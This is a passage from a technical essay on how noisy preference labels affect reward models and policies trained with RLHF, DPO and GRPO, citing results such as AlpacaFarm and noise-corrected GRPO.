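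Accuracy held up better. Shen and colleagues describe it as unaffected until 30–40% of the labels are flipped, which somewhat overstates their results. With 30% flipped, 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 88% of their peak accuracy on held-out pairs, but one kept only 79%. If peak accuracy were 70%, guessing would keep 71% of it by being right half the time, so that model may have been close to chance. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a gradual decline on the RewardBench benchmark, from 0.843 with the original labels to 0.757 when half of them were random, which for win-or-lose labels would be a flip rate of 25%.

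Policies seem more sensitive to label errors. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model on human comparisons and used it to label pairs of answers from a 770-million-parameter model. They added errors to these labels and trained the smaller model on them with DPO. They also used the gold reward model to measure how often the trained model's answers beat those of the starting model.

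When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time with 45% of the labels wrong, but it lost more often than it won when the labels were completely random.

A stable accuracy and a falling win rate are compatible. Pair accuracy depends only on the order of the learned rewards, whereas a policy trained with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps. The three-answer example can produce both results. Suppose the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and each pair has unlimited labels. The table gives the trained policy's win rate against the reference policy, counting a tie as half a win:

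| Flip rate | Pair accuracy | Learned gap between neighbours | Win rate, β = 1 | Win rate, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 69% | 83% |
| 20% | 100% | 0.52 | 61% | 83% |
| 30% | 100% | 0.34 | 57% | 82% |
| 40% | 100% | 0.16 | 54% | 76% |
| 45% | 100% | 0.08 | 52% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |

With β = 0.1, the policy almost always answers A when the labels are clean, so the gaps can shrink a lot before its answers change. The win rate then drops by 26 points between flip rates of 40% and 50%. The curve that Gao, Alon and Metzler measured has a similar shape, although limited data also hurt their policies, which this example leaves out.

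If this explanation is right, pair accuracy should predict results better for best-of-N, which uses only the order of the reward scores, than for training with a KL penalty. *RewardBench 2* (2025) partly supports this. Accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicted best-of-N performance, but RLHF performance also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family. Earlier work that it cites found that how widely a reward model's scores vary also affects RLHF.

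Other evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak correlation between a reward model's accuracy and how well the resulting policy performed. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, of the several measures it compared, accuracy best predicted crowdsourced human votes on the language models trained with the reward models. Accuracy may therefore be a reasonable way to compare reward models, but it may not show how much flipped labels have harmed a policy.

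Gao, Alon and Metzler also compared uniform flips, Bradley–Terry errors, and normally distributed errors in the gold reward. At the same overall error rate, all three did similar harm. However, the better answer is still more likely to win under all three, so the experiment doesn't cover annotators who consistently favour the wrong kind of answer.

### Rankings of methods

AlpacaFarm offers a direct test of whether methods rank in the same order. Dubois and colleagues trained and judged each method with simulated annotators, and then trained and judged most of them with people. The win rates against Davinci003 were:

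| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 46.8% | not tested |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 demonstrations | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 demonstrations (the starting model) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Further fine-tuning on preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |

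Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on its own best-of-N answers. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.98, but this includes four existing models, such as GPT-4, that the researchers didn't train. Comparing those models tests only whether simulated judges agree with human ones. For the six methods tested both ways, the correlation is 0.94, and only the two models trained on demonstrations alone switch places.

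The four methods that use preferences ranked in the same order in simulation and with people, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The sizes of the gains didn't carry over as well. Expert iteration improved on the starting model by 5.2 points in simulation but by only 1.4 with people, which is within the margin of error. It is still unclear how DPO compares with reward-first training, because DPO tied with PPO in simulation and people never judged it.

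This test trained the same language model with human labels and with simulated ones, so it supports replacing human labels with carefully designed simulated ones. It isn't evidence that experiments on a table of 100 options would rank the methods correctly.

Rankings can also change with the reliability of the labels. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied tasks that are hard to supervise, using school maths problems, database queries and safe instruction-following. A small language model wrote the demonstrations for fine-tuning a larger one (7 or 70 billion parameters), and a classifier built on the same small model then labelled pairs of the larger model's answers.

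Fine-tuning made the larger model better than its supervisor, but several rounds of DPO added little or nothing. On the maths problems, DPO did help when the labels came from checking against the correct answers. The researchers' alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to improve the demonstrations. Two models each train on one half of the demonstrations and write new answers for the other half. If the annotator prefers a new answer, it can replace the old demonstration, and a fresh model then trains on the updated set.

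This method beat DPO in all four simulated settings where both the demonstrations and the comparisons were unreliable. When supervision was reliable, DPO worked well and the refinement was unnecessary. An experiment with error-free labels could therefore favour a method that does badly on tasks annotators find difficult.

The training data can matter more than the training method. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared five preference methods on topics or formats that differed from the ones with human labels. For example, models trained on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts were tested on summarising news articles. With one 8-billion-parameter model, the highest win rate on news (83.4%) came from fine-tuning on summaries written by a larger model, without any preference training. Adapting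 the training data in this way often mattered more than the choice of preference method, but it also made outputs less varied. An experiment can't detect this effect if it tests every method on the same kind of options it was trained on.

### Numbers

Specific settings carry over poorly, even between simulated and human labels for the same model. Dubois and colleagues settled on a KL penalty of 0.02 for PPO with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. They attribute such differences to changes in the scale of the learned reward. This fits the earlier result that labels determine the reward's scale only relative to the noise, so the effect of a given KL penalty β depends on the noise too. A flip rate of 25% halves small gaps in the learned reward, which could explain part of the tenfold difference but probably not all of it. The length of training did carry over. PPO's performance peaked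 after 40 to 80 steps with both kinds of labels.

The flip rate that best imitated training with people was a bad choice for producing a good model. In comparisons judged by people, PPO trained on simulated labels flipped at that rate won 43%, slightly less than the starting model's 44%. PPO trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50%, and PPO trained on human labels won 55%.

Even whether to raise or lower β depends on the kind of error. Gao, Alon and Metzler found that raising β generally didn't help with random errors and sometimes made the results worse. Ye and colleagues found the opposite with labels from a small model. A small β worked best when the comparisons were reliable, but when they were unreliable, only a suitably large β led to any improvement on the maths problems.

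A plausible explanation is that random errors already shrink the learned gaps, which acts like a stronger penalty. A small model, however, tends to repeat the same mistakes, so its labels can teach the policy a strong preference for wrong answers. A larger β limits that damage but also prevents the large changes the policy needs to unlearn mistakes in its demonstrations.

Ye and colleagues then replaced the small model with people working under time pressure. Annotators had one to two minutes to write a demonstration and 30 to 60 seconds to compare two answers. The researchers used this data to train a model with 70 billion parameters. DPO improved quickly and then levelled off with a small β, and improved slowly with a large one. The results most resembled the simulations with poor demonstrations but reliable comparisons. On this task, the small model therefore understated annotators' reliability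 more than the researchers intended, and a β chosen to suit its errors might have been too large for human data.

People's error rates also depend on how researchers prepare them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) used a task with a known reward and trained people to judge behaviour as a particular preference model assumes. Their labels fitted that model better than a control group's labels did. When people were trained to judge by regret, the rewards learned from their labels also led to near-optimal behaviour more often. A noise temperature estimated from one group of annotators may therefore not apply to a group given different instructions.

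Flip rates from different experiments aren't directly comparable. Gao, Alon and Metzler began with labels that always matched their gold reward model, but Shen and colleagues flipped labels in datasets that already contained an unknown number of errors. If 20% of the labels are already wrong, randomly flipping 30% of all labels raises the error rate to 38%.

### Errors in AI feedback and checkable rewards

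Developers now use other sources of reward besides human preferences. These include AI feedback, where a language model makes the comparisons, and checkable rewards, such as whether a maths answer is correct. According to the RLHF Book, synthetic preference data performs about as well as human data in academic work, but leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Outsiders therefore can't easily study that data, and the public datasets used in most experiments may not resemble it.

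Checkable rewards make it possible to compare simulated errors with those of real reward models. El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, did this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. The true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let ρ⁺ be the probability that a wrong answer gets a reward of 1, and ρ⁻ the probability that a correct answer gets 0. The corrected reward is:

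(observed reward − ρ⁺)/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

As in robust DPO, the errors cancel on average. With a false positive rate ρ⁺ = 0.2 and a false negative rate ρ⁻ = 0.3, the correction changes an observed reward of 1 to 1.6 and an observed reward of 0 to −0.4. The corrected reward then averages 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The researchers first corrupted the true rewards at random with known error rates. They then replaced them with the scores of existing reward models, whose error rates they estimated from data. One of these models had nearly the same error rates as one of the random settings. The accuracies on school maths problems, for a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, were:

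| Policy | Source of errors | ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Random | 0.200, 0.300 | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reward model | 0.216, 0.324 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Random | 0.200, 0.300 | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Reward model | 0.216, 0.324 | 64.0% | 68.5% |

The correction helped in every case, so its benefit carried over from simulated errors to real ones, but the size of the effect differed. At similar error rates, random errors lowered accuracy much more than the reward model's errors did, and correcting them led to larger gains. The error rate alone was therefore not enough to predict how much accuracy would fall.

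It is also unclear whether the gains come from modelling the errors. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so the ρ⁺ in the numerator cancels. This leaves the ordinary signal multiplied by 1/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻), or about 2 in these four cases. Relative to the KL penalty, this is the same as halving β, so tuning β might achieve as much without estimating the error rates. For Llama, the corrected runs did better than training on error-free rewards (65.7%), which removing noise alone can't explain. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may also act as regularisation.

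The estimated rates may not fit the answers that the policy gives during training. The researchers estimated them from a sample of correct answers after corrupting half of them, but a policy can make other kinds of mistakes, and its mistakes can change as it learns. The correction helped less on programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs. Accuracy rose from 9.0% to 10.5% for Qwen and from 8.6% to 8.7% for Llama.

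### What small experiments leave out

In a three-answer example, an experimenter can compare every pair thousands of times. A language model can give so many answers that almost none of them appear in the data, and most pairs that do appear have a single label. This weakens the guarantee that uniform flips preserve the order of the rewards, which relied on unlimited labels and equal numbers of comparisons. It also weakens results that assume training reaches the best penalised policy, since training can sample only a tiny fraction of the answers.

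Language models also start with features learned in pretraining, so a label for one answer changes the scores of similar answers. This makes any estimate of how many labels are needed less reliable. Flipped labels may average out across similar answers, and then a calculation that treats each answer separately would overstate the number needed. But if the features link length with quality, a few biased labels can raise the scores of long answers in general. The number of labels is also not enough to predict performance, since Shen and colleagues found that 10,000 comparisons from one dataset could lead to better benchmark results than 140,000 from another. The proof of the 2026 scaling law doesn't account for the effect of a label on similar answers.

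Many small experiments also train and test on the same options. A language model under strong optimisation can move towards answers unlike any in the comparisons, where the learned reward may be badly wrong. This casts doubt on the prediction that true reward keeps rising when errors are independent and light-tailed. The light tails measured in two reward models are only weak reassurance, because the measurements used mostly random samples.

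The comparisons in a fixed dataset don't change as the policy does, but developers can collect new labels on the current policy's answers. These labels may correct the reward where the policy has begun to exploit it. Results about when overoptimisation begins, and about whether DPO or reward-first training does better, may therefore differ when developers keep collecting labels. New labels don't guarantee an improvement, though. DPO stalled in Ye and colleagues' simulations even with fresh comparisons each round.

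Finally, unlike a hidden reward formula and a learned table of rewards, a gold reward model and the reward models that imitate it may share flaws. Dubois and colleagues found that simulated annotators preferred answers from the model that powered them. A shared flaw can make the experiment overstate the policy's true gain and miss part of the overoptimisation, and it could make an ensemble or a corrected loss look better than it is. Having people compare a sample of answers from before and after the gold reward's peak would help detect this.
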